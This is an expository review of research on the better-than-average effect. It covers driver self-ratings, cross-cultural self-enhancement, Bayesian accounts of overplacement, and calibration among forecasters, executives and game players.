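# The better-than-average effect and how people judge their own forecasting and safety skill

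## Surveys in which most people rank themselves above average

The better-than-average effect is the finding that most people in a group rate themselves above the group's average or median. Psychologists also call it illusory superiority, or the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional Minnesota town in Garrison Keillor's radio stories where all the children are above average. Drivers are the usual example, but the effect appears in many other groups. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 124 published articles, whose participants included college professors, truck drivers and prisoners.

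The word "overconfidence" covers at least three different errors. Suppose a hundred people take a twenty-question quiz, and one of them, Maria, gets twelve right. If she believes she got sixteen, she is overestimating her own performance, regardless of how anyone else did. This error is called overestimation. If she believes she came tenth when she came fortieth, she is ranking herself too high among others, which is overplacement. If she is 95% sure that her score is between fifteen and seventeen, and on quiz after quiz her true score falls outside equally narrow ranges, she shows overprecision, which is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy justifies. A person can make one of these errors without the others. If the quiz was harder than anyone noticed, Maria can overestimate her score by four points and still be right that she beat most of the room. The surveys in this section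 ask about rank, so they bear only on overplacement, and only in the group as a whole, not in any one person.

Most people can be right to rank themselves above average if "average" means the mean. Suppose nine of ten drivers had no accidents in the past decade and the tenth had ten. The mean is one accident per driver, and nine of the ten did better than that. The median is zero accidents, and nobody did better than that. In any group, at most half can be above the median. So for skills where a few people are very bad, most respondents can truthfully say they are better than average, but they can't all be right if most say they rank above the median.

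### Drivers, students and teachers

Preston and Harris (1965), in *Psychology of Drivers in Traffic Accidents*, interviewed fifty drivers whose accidents had put them in the hospital and fifty matched drivers with no such history. The two groups rated their own driving about equally well. The drivers did not have to rank themselves against others, but the study inspired a later one in which participants did.

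In a laboratory study reported in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to compare either their driving safety or their driving skill with that of the other participants. Svenson told them that, by definition, some driver is the least safe (or skilled) and some driver the most. Svenson also acknowledged that the comparison was hard because they did not know everyone in the group or how they drove, and asked for the most accurate estimate they could make. Participants marked one of ten percentile classes, from 0–10% for the least safe or skilled to 91–100% for the most.

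Of the Americans, 88% put themselves in the upper half for safety and 93% for skill. Of the Swedes, 77% did so for safety and 69% for skill. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so each percentage is based on about forty people. The difference between the countries supports few conclusions, since the median American was 22 and the median Swede 33. But participants were ranking themselves within their own group, and only half of a group can be in its upper half, so a skewed distribution of safety or skill cannot make all these answers correct.

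For almost forty years nobody seems to have repeated the study closely with a large sample. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) did so in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, using 1,203 American drivers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance. Each driver rated both safety and skill on one of three randomly assigned scales: Svenson's ten classes as best the team could reconstruct them, the same classes with an extra box for "50% (average)", or a seven-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average".

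| Study and scale | Above the middle for safety | Above the middle for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, United States | 88% | 93% |
| Svenson, Sweden | 77% | 69% |
| Koppel and colleagues, ten classes | 93% | 91% |
| Koppel and colleagues, classes with a midpoint | 91% | 78% |
| Koppel and colleagues, seven-point scale | 81% | 75% |

The scales are not quite interchangeable, because Svenson's has no "average" option and drivers who think they are average must place themselves above or below the middle. When Koppel and colleagues added that option, 15% of respondents chose it for skill, and 78% placed themselves above the middle, compared with 91% without it. Some of the excess above the middle in the original design may therefore come from drivers who think they are average but choose a higher class. Most of it does not, since only 7% rated their skill below average even when they could choose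 "average".

The change in comparison group matters more for what the result can prove. Svenson's participants compared themselves with one another, so some of them must have overrated themselves. The 1,203 online workers compared themselves with all the drivers in their state, and they could all be better than most of those drivers. It would be strange if nine in ten were, especially given the agreement with Svenson, so the result suggests that some overrated themselves but does not prove it.

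The best-known early surveys are open to the same doubt. In 1976–77 the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam, asked about a million test takers to compare themselves with others. Zell and colleagues cite figures showing that 60% thought themselves above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with other people. If the students were comparing themselves with everyone their age, part of that surplus may be real, since teenagers who apply to college have probably captained more teams than those who don't. In a University of Nebraska survey that Cross reported in 1977, 94% of the faculty rated themselves above-average teachers. They could in principle all be right, if a very small number of extremely bad lecturers pulled the mean below nearly everyone else.

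### Four ways of asking

Zell and colleagues gathered 291 independent samples with more than 950,000 participants, though five very large samples account for all but about 45,000 of them. They measured the effect as the difference between the average self-rating and the midpoint of the scale (or the average rating of other people), divided by the standard deviation of those ratings or differences. Across all samples, the effect was 0.78, which is large by the conventions of the field. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would put about 78% of people above the midpoint.

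Researchers have asked the question in four main ways. The last column of the table gives the estimate under the deliberately harsh assumption that journals strongly favored results showing the effect.

| Method | What the respondent does | Samples | Effect size | Under the harsh assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Rates self against the average person on one scale | 120 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
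| Indirect | Rates self and the average person on separate scales | 102 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Forced choice | Says "above average" or "below average" | 7 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | Gives a place in the ranking | 45 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Asking people for their percentile is the most rigorous method, and it yields the smallest and least robust effect. The harsh assumption about selective publication is a stress test, not an estimate of what journals did. Under milder assumptions the overall effect barely changes, and Zell and colleagues conclude that selective publication has inflated it only slightly. Even so, much of the large effect in the literature comes from questions about the "average" person, which are the easiest to answer favorably without being wrong.

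The size of the effect depends at least as much on what people are rating. It is 0.89 for personality traits and 0.51 for abilities, probably because no one can check a claim to be considerate. Under the same harsh assumption, the figure for abilities drops to 0.09. Difficulty can reverse the effect. In seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, people put themselves well above average at the easy ones (1.10) and clearly below average at the hard ones (−0.52), such as juggling or computer programming. The driving result therefore may not hold for rarer and harder skills.

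Other conditions change the size of the effect but not its direction. People rate themselves further above average on good qualities than below average on bad ones (0.92 against 0.62 in studies that measured both). The effect is also larger when people rate themselves on many traits rather than a few. It does not differ between women and men, or between students and non-students. Older samples show a smaller effect, with a predicted 0.88 at age 20 and 0.44 at age 70, although among the drivers Koppel and colleagues surveyed, self-ratings rose with age and driving experience.

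The average of 0.78 does not describe any particular case very well because effects vary widely between samples. In the meta-analysis, the estimated standard deviation of true effects across settings is about 0.54, so an effect near zero in some settings would not be very surprising.

### Whether the effect is Western

Zell and colleagues label 222 of the 291 samples European American, a category that includes Britons and Australians. Only 36 samples come from East Asia. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether people elsewhere think this well of themselves. Much of the disagreement is about self-enhancement, the motive to see oneself favorably.

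Steven Heine, a cultural psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and several colleagues argue that East Asians largely lack the motive to think highly of themselves. In their view, people everywhere may want to be good by their own culture's standards, but people in Japan, China or Korea pursue this by maintaining face rather than high self-regard. Heine and Hamamura (2007), in *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement*, pooled 91 comparisons between East Asians and Westerners and found that Westerners self-enhanced more, by 0.84 standard deviations. In the studies that could measure the effect within each culture, it was 0.87 for Westerners, 0.52 for Asian Americans and −0.01 for East Asians.

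The East Asian average of zero combines positive and negative results from different methods. On better-than-average questions, East Asians favored themselves by 0.38, compared with 1.31 for Westerners. They also favored themselves when estimating whether misfortunes were more likely to happen to them or to the average person. On the other twelve methods, East Asians were self-critical, at −0.24, while Westerners still favored themselves, at 0.68. One of these methods compares how people rate themselves with how others rate them. American students tend to rate themselves higher than others rate them, and Japanese students lower.

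Heine and Hamamura attribute the discrepancy to the better-than-average question itself. People rate nearly any single member of a group they like above the group's average. They do this for a randomly chosen student and even for a randomly chosen soap fragrance, where vanity can hardly be the reason. This tendency raises a person's rating of herself against "the average student" whether or not she thinks well of herself. To remove its effect, Hamamura, Heine and Takemoto had Japanese and Canadian participants rate themselves, the average other and a random stranger. Both groups rated themselves above the average other. The Canadians also rated themselves above the stranger, while the Japanese rated themselves below.

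The opposing camp, led by Constantine Sedikides at the University of Southampton and Lowell Gaertner at the University of Tennessee, holds that everyone self-enhances on the traits their culture values. In *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015) compare the motive to hunger, in that culture can change how much people eat but not how hungry they get. In their central experiment, from 2003, American and Japanese students imagined belonging to a sixteen-person business task force and compared themselves with its typical member. The Americans rated themselves further above that member on individualistic traits such as "independent" and "original", while the Japanese did so on collectivistic traits such as "cooperative" and "loyal".

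Heine (2005) challenged that work, and Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea responded the same year with a meta-analysis that, according to Zell and colleagues, covered seven studies. Sedikides and colleagues again reported that Easterners favored themselves more on collectivistic traits and Westerners more on individualistic ones. They also found that people in both groups favored themselves more on traits that mattered more to them personally.

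Each side then criticized the other's choice of studies. In *On Pancultural Self-Enhancement*, Gaertner, Sedikides and Chang (2008) object that Heine and Hamamura lumped all traits together. If researchers mostly ask about qualities that Westerners prize, they argue, East Asians will look modest on either theory. They also object to studies that sort traits into individualistic and collectivistic without first checking the sorting with participants. Some papers had classed "hardworking" as individualistic and others as collectivistic. In *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* (2007), Heine and colleagues object to ignoring findings from methods other than the better-than-average question, because those methods give conflicting results. When they analyzed the effects from all the studies together, they found no support for self-enhancement across cultures.

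Gaertner and colleagues have two good replies to the soap-fragrance argument. First, the quirk lifts a single person above the average only if the rater already regards that person favorably, so it presupposes some of the self-regard that Heine denies. Second, it does not easily explain why the effect appears or disappears depending on the importance of the trait. Hamamura and his co-authors answer the second point by arguing that the most admired traits are also the ones on which any individual gains most over the average. Gaertner and colleagues also reply that the effect shrinks but survives when people compare themselves with a specific individual. This reply is weaker because the evidence they cite comes from Americans, who are not the people in dispute.

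Sedikides and colleagues report that East Asians score higher than Westerners on a modesty scale and lower on self-esteem, and that the gap in self-esteem disappears after adjusting for modesty. They infer that East Asians hold back in what they say about themselves. That may be right, but people who privately think less of themselves would presumably also score as modest, in which case the adjustment would also remove a real difference in self-esteem.

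Zell and colleagues, including Sedikides, reexamined the cultural difference using only better-than-average studies. In eleven samples of each group, drawn from studies that tested both, the effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. The East Asian figure nearly matches Heine and Hamamura's 0.38, so the two sides roughly agree on its size but disagree about what produces it. Three of the comparisons separated individualistic from collectivistic traits. The effect on individualistic traits was 1.20 for European Americans and 0.41 for East Asians, while on collectivistic traits it was 0.96 and 1.03, respectively.

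This supports half of Sedikides's theory, since East Asians do claim a great deal of superiority when asked about loyalty or cooperation. It counts against the other half, because Westerners claimed about as much superiority on collectivistic traits as on individualistic ones, whereas Gaertner and colleagues had written that the effect does not emerge for Westerners on collectivistic traits. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on only three comparisons. East Asians also rank themselves above average, by less than Westerners overall but by about as much on traits their culture prizes. Better-than-average questions are poorly suited to showing whether a wish to feel superior causes this.

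### Which respondents are wrong

Some people who call themselves above average are above average. Zell and colleagues give the example of Serena Williams rating her own athleticism, and they stress that the effect is a bias of groups, which doesn't show that any particular person is wrong. Suppose a hundred drivers answer as Svenson's Americans did about skill. Ninety-three place themselves in the upper half, but only fifty can belong there, so at least forty-three are mistaken. If the seven who don't place themselves in the upper half all belong there, the number of wrong answers rises to fifty-seven. The actual number is somewhere in that range, and the survey results don't show which drivers are wrong.

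The answers could still be a useful guide to who drives well. If every driver placed themselves twenty percentile points too high, as far as the scale allowed, the group would show a strong better-than-average effect, but its members would still have ranked themselves in the right order, apart from some crowding at the top. Self-ratings unrelated to ability could also produce Svenson's 93%. Even a driver who is plainly wrong may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the little evidence that drivers get about one another. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement of the driving itself, which Svenson did not have.

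## Why people rank themselves above average, and when it is a mistake

Moore and Small (2007) report that people consistently rank themselves below average at juggling. Self-enhancement, the obvious explanation for the better-than-average effect, doesn't explain this, because someone who only wanted to feel superior would have no reason to rank herself below average.

The psychologist Justin Kruger showed the reversal in 1999 with 37 students at Cornell University, who estimated their percentile among classmates for four easy skills and four hard ones. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) repeated the study with 240 American online workers. The table gives the average percentile each group claimed, where 50 is the middle.

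| Skill | Kruger's students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Kruger's explanation was egocentrism, meaning that when people compare themselves with others, they give too much weight to what they know of themselves and too little to others. Someone who can't juggle ranks herself near the bottom without considering that hardly anyone else can juggle either. To test this, Kruger also had the students rate their own ability and their classmates' ability separately, and used both ratings to predict the percentile they claimed. In a balanced comparison, the two ratings would have weights of about equal size and opposite sign. The students' ratings of their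 own ability had a weight of 0.89 for both driving and juggling. Their ratings of their classmates' ability had a weight of only −0.25 for driving and −0.16 for juggling, and the juggling weight was too small to distinguish from zero.

Korbmacher and colleagues also asked two other groups to rate themselves on easier or harder versions of the same skills. Workers put themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, but at the 41st for driving a manual car abroad on the other side of the road, although that would be harder for everyone. Asking about saving 20% of one's income rather than 3% made almost no difference. Svenson's result may therefore come partly from how easy ordinary driving is for people who do it regularly.

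The wording of the question also matters. Most studies put the respondent first by asking how they compare with the average person. Focalism is the tendency to give too much weight to whoever the question puts first. Eiser, Pahl and Prins (2001), in *Optimism, Pessimism, and the Direction of Self–Other Comparisons*, tested it with students predicting their exam performance. When students compared themselves with others, their answers depended on their estimates of themselves but not on their estimates of others. Reversing the question made their answers depend on both estimates and favor themselves less. Pahl and Eiser (2005), in *Valence, comparison focus and self-positivity biases*, also found a smaller effect when they put the average person first in questions about traits. But neither egocentrism nor focalism fully explains the effect. As Zell and colleagues note, it remains when people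 rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, which leaves no comparison for either bias to distort.

The best evidence for self-enhancement comes from an experiment in which people unknowingly judged their own behavior. Alicke, Vredenburg and colleagues (2001), in *The "Better Than Myself Effect"*, asked participants how often they acted on traits such as cooperativeness when they had the chance, and then had them rate themselves on those traits. About six weeks later, the researchers showed participants their own estimates, presented as the average of their peers' estimates, and asked them to rate the average person on the same traits. Participants still rated themselves more favorably than this "average" person. They did the same when the estimates supposedly came from one randomly chosen peer, so a general preference for individuals over groups does not explain the result.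 Ignorance of how others behave doesn't easily explain it either, since participants had seen the figures. But they could have known things about their own conduct that the figures left out, such as a good reason for refusing to cooperate.

In a 2012 experiment by the psychologist Jonathon Brown, which Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received negative feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people who had received none. This suggests that people raise their opinion of themselves when something threatens it. Zell and colleagues also offer another reading, that the feedback led people to look for information confirming what they already believed about themselves. The pattern across traits does fit self-enhancement, the desire to see oneself favorably. *On being better than average in values* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest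 for attributes that are subjective, abstract, moral or personally important. But vague traits also let people choose their own definitions, so a cautious driver and a fast one can each be better than most by their own standard.

### Knowing little about oneself and less about others

People can also rank themselves too high without being vain or comparing carelessly. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) starts from the observation that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. When people have poor information, a sensible estimate stays close to what they expected beforehand, so their estimates of others should stay closer to that expectation than their estimates of themselves.

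Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, expects the same of other students, and then learns that she scored 9. Either the quiz was easier than she expected, or she was unusually able or lucky. If she gives the two explanations equal weight, she credits two of the four extra points to the quiz and two to her own ability or luck. Only the easier quiz would have raised the other students' scores, so she expects them to have averaged 7. If she had scored 1, the same reasoning would lead her to expect an average of 3 from the others and to believe she had done worse than most.

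In the model, her score is S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is her own luck and ability relative to others. She learns the sum but not its parts. If she expected an average of m and scored x, her best estimate of S is

αm + (1 − α)x, where α = v_L / (v_S + v_L).

Here v_S is the variance she expected in how easy quizzes are, and v_L is the variance she expected in people's luck and ability. If the two are equal, α is one half, which gives the 7 and the 3 above. The closer α is to zero, the more she attributes her score to how easy the quiz was, and the less she overplaces herself.

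Everyone in a class can reason this way at once. If the quiz was so easy that all thirty students scored 9, each will reasonably but wrongly think she beat the typical classmate by two points.

Before she learns her score, the student has only a rough impression of how she did, so her estimate of her own score also stays closer to 5 than it should. Moore and Healy therefore predict that on easy quizzes people will underestimate their own scores, underestimate others' scores even more, and so overplace themselves. On hard quizzes they predict the reverse.

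Moore and Healy tested this with 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes (six easy, six medium and six hard) on subjects such as history and sports. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate predictions. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start out believing that they were generally better. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, gives the average estimates made after the quizzes.

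| Quiz | Actual own score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of other's score | Estimate of other's score after learning one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | 8.50 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 2.35 |

Moore and Healy measured overplacement by subtracting a participant's real lead over the other person from the lead she believed she had. Participants overplaced themselves by 0.48 points on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 on hard ones. On medium quizzes, the difference was close to zero. These errors did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds, even though participants learned both scores after each round.

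Overprecision differed in that participants were too sure of themselves at every level of difficulty, and the model does not explain why. For each prediction, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the participant had given about 90% probability. These ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time overall, with 55% for predictions made before a quiz and about 85% for those made after it.

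The same reasoning may apply outside quizzes. Moore and Healy cite evidence that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. A wish to feel safe would explain only the second belief. If smokers are unsure of their own risk and even less sure of other smokers' risk, they can overestimate both, and overestimate other smokers' risk more.

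Kruger's account and Moore and Healy's make similar predictions but explain the mistake differently. Kruger argues that people have a view of others' ability but neglect it when comparing, while Moore and Healy argue that people use the information they have, but it is poor. Moore and Healy's participants estimated their own scores and others' scores separately, so neglect in making a comparison cannot explain the gap between the two estimates. But Moore and Healy acknowledge that their model cannot explain why direct comparisons usually produce larger effects than separate ratings. They also say that motives have real effects on confidence, which their theory does not cover. Grieco and Hogarth tested the model in four experiments, and it correctly predicted how people estimated their own scores. When people placed themselves relative to others, they showed no overconfidence, and they were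 extremely underconfident when they had to choose between several alternatives.

### How most people can reasonably claim to be above average

The simplest defense of drivers who rank themselves above average is that a few people with many accidents raise the mean, so most drivers can be safer than it. Accident records support this. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (Elvik, 2013) gives data sets in which about 70% to 90% of drivers were safer than the mean. A clean record over a short period is partly luck, so Elvik also estimated drivers' long-term accident rates, and again found that a large majority were safer than the mean. On the seven-point scale, 81% of Koppel and colleagues' drivers called themselves safer than average. That share is within Elvik's range, so it could be right even if many of the individual answers were wrong. The defense does not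 apply to Svenson's drivers, who placed themselves in percentile classes, because a few drivers with many accidents do not shift percentile ranks the way they shift the mean.

In *Overconfidence?* (2007), the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra make an argument that does apply to percentiles. They argue that there is nothing wrong with a majority rating itself above the median, because a belief can be reasonable on the evidence a person has and still be false. Benoît, Dubra and Moore illustrate this with accidents in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2013).

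In a hypothetical group of 90 drivers, 30 have low skill, 30 medium and 30 high. Their chances of an accident over some period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first, none of them knows how skilled she is. By the end of the period, 54 have had no accident: 6 with low skill, 18 with medium and all 30 with high. If a driver knows only that she is one of these 54, her chance of being highly skilled is 30 in 54, or 56%, so she should conclude that she is probably in the top third. So 60% of the drivers correctly infer that they are probably in the top third, and therefore better than average, although only a third of all drivers can be in the top third.

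There is a limit to how many people can reasonably hold such a belief. Suppose that a share x of a group believe, each with probability at least q, that they are in the top y of the group, where y is smaller than q. If their probabilities are right on average, then at least qx of the whole group must really be in the top y. But no more than y can be. The beliefs can therefore be rational only if

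qx ≤ y.

The accident example is exactly at the limit, since 5/9 of 60% is one third. The limit is very loose for claims about the upper half, because nearly everyone can reasonably say they are in it if they only have to think it slightly more likely than not. Many of the 93% of Americans in Svenson's study who put themselves in the upper half for skill must have been wrong, but the figure doesn't show that any of them reasoned badly.

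Claims about the top 30% are a stricter test. If drivers marked one of the top three classes only when they thought they had at least an even chance of belonging there, q is 0.5 and y is 0.3, so at most 60% of drivers could reasonably make the claim. Svenson's Americans exceeded that limit for safety, at 82.5%. The other three results were below it, at 58.5% for American skill, 51.4% for Swedish safety and about 40% for Swedish skill. Benoît and colleagues describe the 82.5% as a figure for driving skill, but it comes from the safety question.

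The value of q is an assumption, because Svenson did not ask how sure the drivers were. If they needed to be 60% sure before placing themselves in the top 30%, the limit falls to 50%, and the American skill ratings and Swedish safety ratings also exceed it. If being 36% sure was enough, even the American safety ratings are within the limit. That threshold is plausible for someone choosing the most likely of ten classes.

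### Bets on quiz scores

To find out how sure people are, Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments with money at stake. They used easy quizzes of math and logic puzzles, because easy tasks produce the strongest better-than-average effect. For the first experiment, they also chose an advertisement headed "Test yourself", which was likely to attract confident people.

The 129 participants in the first experiment saw sample questions and then chose between two ways to win $10. They could bet that they would score in the top half or draw a poker chip from a bag with known odds. When the bag offered a 50% chance of winning, 74% preferred to bet on their score. Of these, 22% switched to the bag when its odds rose to 60%, so they were not very sure that they were above the median.

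When the bet was on reaching the top 30%, 52% of participants preferred it to a draw from the bag with a 50% chance of winning. This is below the 60% limit, so their beliefs could have been rational. Their scores provided a stricter test. If each of the 67 people who made this bet had at least an even chance, about half or more should have reached the top 30%. Only 22 (33%) did. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time.

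In the second experiment, 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of scoring in the top half on the real one. In a rational group, these chances must average 50%, or almost 52% here because participants could choose only even numbers. The students' average was 67%. The 31 students with perfect practice scores gave themselves an average chance of 71%, and 71% of them reached the top half. The 36 who got three or four practice questions right were nearly as confident, at just under 70%, but only about 40% of them reached the top half.

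These students may have taken a decent practice score as a sign of talent when the quiz was easy for everyone, as in Moore and Healy's model. Benoît and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants how earlier groups had scored. In the first experiment, half the participants saw a chart of earlier scores before betting. They bet no differently from the rest, which is some evidence against this explanation. The same experiment gives little support to self-enhancement. The researchers told half the participants that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. This did not change their bets, though it lowered their average score from 18.0 to 16.6 out of 20.

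Benoît and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their results. Some people like betting on themselves because it gives them a sense of control or makes them look good, and overstating their chances by 30 percentage points cost only about $3 on average in the first experiment and less than 54 cents in the second. The payment rule in the second experiment was also hard to understand, and some students may have thought they would gain by exaggerating. The quizzes also may not have measured the ability that participants thought they were betting on. In the published version (2015), Benoît and colleagues therefore say only that the results cannot come from rational people "who care only about money".

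Other experiments suggest that people sincerely believe they are above average. Zell and colleagues cite studies in which people who thought they were above average were willing to bet on it, and in which paying people for accurate self-assessments did not remove the bias. But a sincere belief can also be reasonable, and few experiments test whether it is. Benoît and colleagues report that Merkle and Weber (2011) and Burks and colleagues (2013) ran such tests and found overplacement, while Clark and Friesen (2008) and Moore and Healy found no such bias. Benoît and colleagues consider it an open question how common and how large overplacement is.

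## Forecasters, executives and chess players compared with their records

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) explains the better-than-average effect by saying that people replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked whether they drive better than average, they consider whether they drive well, which most drivers think they do, and don't think about how well others drive. This explanation is close to Kruger's egocentrism. Like Kruger, Kahneman supports it by noting that people rank themselves below average at things they find hard, such as starting conversations with strangers.

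Kahneman is more interested in people who stake money on their self-assessments. About 35% of small businesses in the United States survive for five years. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in 1988, in which 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or higher and a third said they were certain to succeed. On average, they gave "any business like yours" a 60% chance of success. So they seem to have overestimated the chances of businesses like theirs, and rated their own chances even higher.

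The test that Benoît and Dubra applied to drivers can also be applied to founders. If a third of founders are certain of success and another 48% give themselves at least a 70% chance, at least two thirds of all founders must succeed for those beliefs to be right on average, which is nearly twice the five-year survival rate. The comparison is rough because founders may not have meant surviving five years by "success", but only a very generous definition would close the gap.

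For several years, researchers at Duke University asked the chief financial officers of large corporations to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analyzed 11,600 of these forecasts, and Kahneman reports that the correlation between the forecasts and the actual returns was slightly below zero. The executives also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the return, so about 20% of returns should have fallen outside it, but 67% did. To be right 80% of the time, they would have needed a range such as −10% to +30%, more than four times as wide as the ones they gave.

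The executives' narrow ranges show overprecision, but they don't show that any executive ranked himself too high. The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since executives who answer at the same time are all predicting the same return, and one crash can make all of them wrong. Kahneman says a finance chief who gave colleagues the honest range would be laughed out of the room, so executives may state somewhat narrower ranges than they believe. That probably doesn't explain all of the narrowness, because the executives who were most confident about the index were also overconfident about their own firms, which took more risk than others.

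### Competition neglect

Kahneman has asked founders of start-ups how much the outcome will depend on what they do in their own firm. In his small sample, nobody said less than 80%. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo coined the term "competition neglect" for this habit of judging one's chances by one's own plans and skills while ignoring those of rivals. They illustrate it with a Disney studio chairman's explanation of why studios release so many expensive films on the same holiday weekends. He blamed hubris, but he described executives who think about their own story and marketing departments and forget that everyone else is doing the same.

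Camerer and Lovallo tested the idea in 1999 with a game in which participants chose whether to enter a market. Payoffs depended on an entrant's rank, which was decided by either chance or a test of skill. If too many people entered, the entrants lost money as a group. Suppose the top four entrants share $50 and every other entrant loses $10. Nine entrants break even as a group, but ten lose a total of $10.

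*Forecasts of Relative Performance in Tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2007) describes an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo in which more people entered a market when skill decided the ranks than when chance did. Misjudging how many others would enter should have affected both versions, so the extra entry suggests that people overrated their skill relative to the other entrants. Entry rose further when people had signed up knowing that skill would pay. They apparently overlooked that the others had signed up for the same reason, which Camerer and Lovallo call reference-group neglect.

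Moore and Cain later ran the game with an easy test and a hard one. More people entered when the test was easy, and fewer when it was hard, than when chance decided the result. Kruger found the same reversal for easy and hard skills. If markets work the same way, too many people will open restaurants and too few will start businesses that look difficult.

### Calibration and rank in a forecasting tournament

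Founders rarely put their beliefs in a form that anyone can score, but forecasters do. A forecaster has good calibration if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average of

(q − X)²,

where q is the probability she gave and X is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes, so exaggeration doesn't pay. (Some tournaments report twice this figure.)

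Consider two weather forecasters in a city where it rains on half of all days. One says 50% every day. The other says 90% on some days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. The difference is resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the standard decomposition, which for a score where lower is better is

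Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + calibration error.

Here f is the share of events that happened, so f(1 − f) is 0.25 for both forecasters. Both have a calibration error of zero. The resolution is zero for the first and 0.16 for the second. A forecaster can therefore know exactly how far to trust her own probabilities without knowing whether she is the best or the worst forecaster in the city.

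The Good Judgment Project collected data on both kinds of self-knowledge. It was one of five research teams in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, and did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. The 344 questions were deliberately hard ones about world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

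Moore and colleagues compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes occurred. Average confidence was 65.4%, and the forecasters were right 63.3% of the time. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives it as 3%. Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, found an average gap of 9 points, and an older study by Philip Tetlock found a gap of 12 points among political experts.

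The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take or skip an hour of training in probability.

| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered confidence, while teamwork mostly raised accuracy. The training warned people about overconfidence and told them to check how often similar events had happened before, and its effect lasted all year. The forecasters did worst when they were surest. They called an outcome certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true.

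The forecasters were much worse at judging how they compared with others. In the second year, they rated their expertise by placing themselves in one of five equal groups, relative to the other people answering the same question. Accurate placements would have averaged 3, but the 152,660 ratings averaged 2.44. On average, then, the forecasters thought they were less expert than the others, even though they were slightly too sure of their forecasts. This is not very surprising, since people often rank themselves too low on hard tasks. Self-rated expertise also had little relation to accuracy, calibration or Brier scores in any of the three years, which is more troubling. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell how much more they know about a question than they did last month, but have to guess what others know.

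Expertise is not quite the same as forecasting skill, however. Someone could rightly think she knew less than others about Greek politics and still expect to forecast better than they do by relying on base rates. No study appears to have asked forecasters to predict their own rank in a tournament and then compared their predictions with the results.

### Players who know their ratings

The closest evidence comes from games. Park and Santos-Pinto asked players at two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal to predict what share of the field they would beat, and paid them for accuracy. The poker players overestimated their rank by 10 percentiles at one tournament and 7 at the other, and the 60 chess players overestimated theirs by 7. The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses shifted upward, which makes sense in a short tournament that depends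 heavily on luck. The chess players' forecasts were informative, but the players could have improved them by using what they knew about their opponents' strength.

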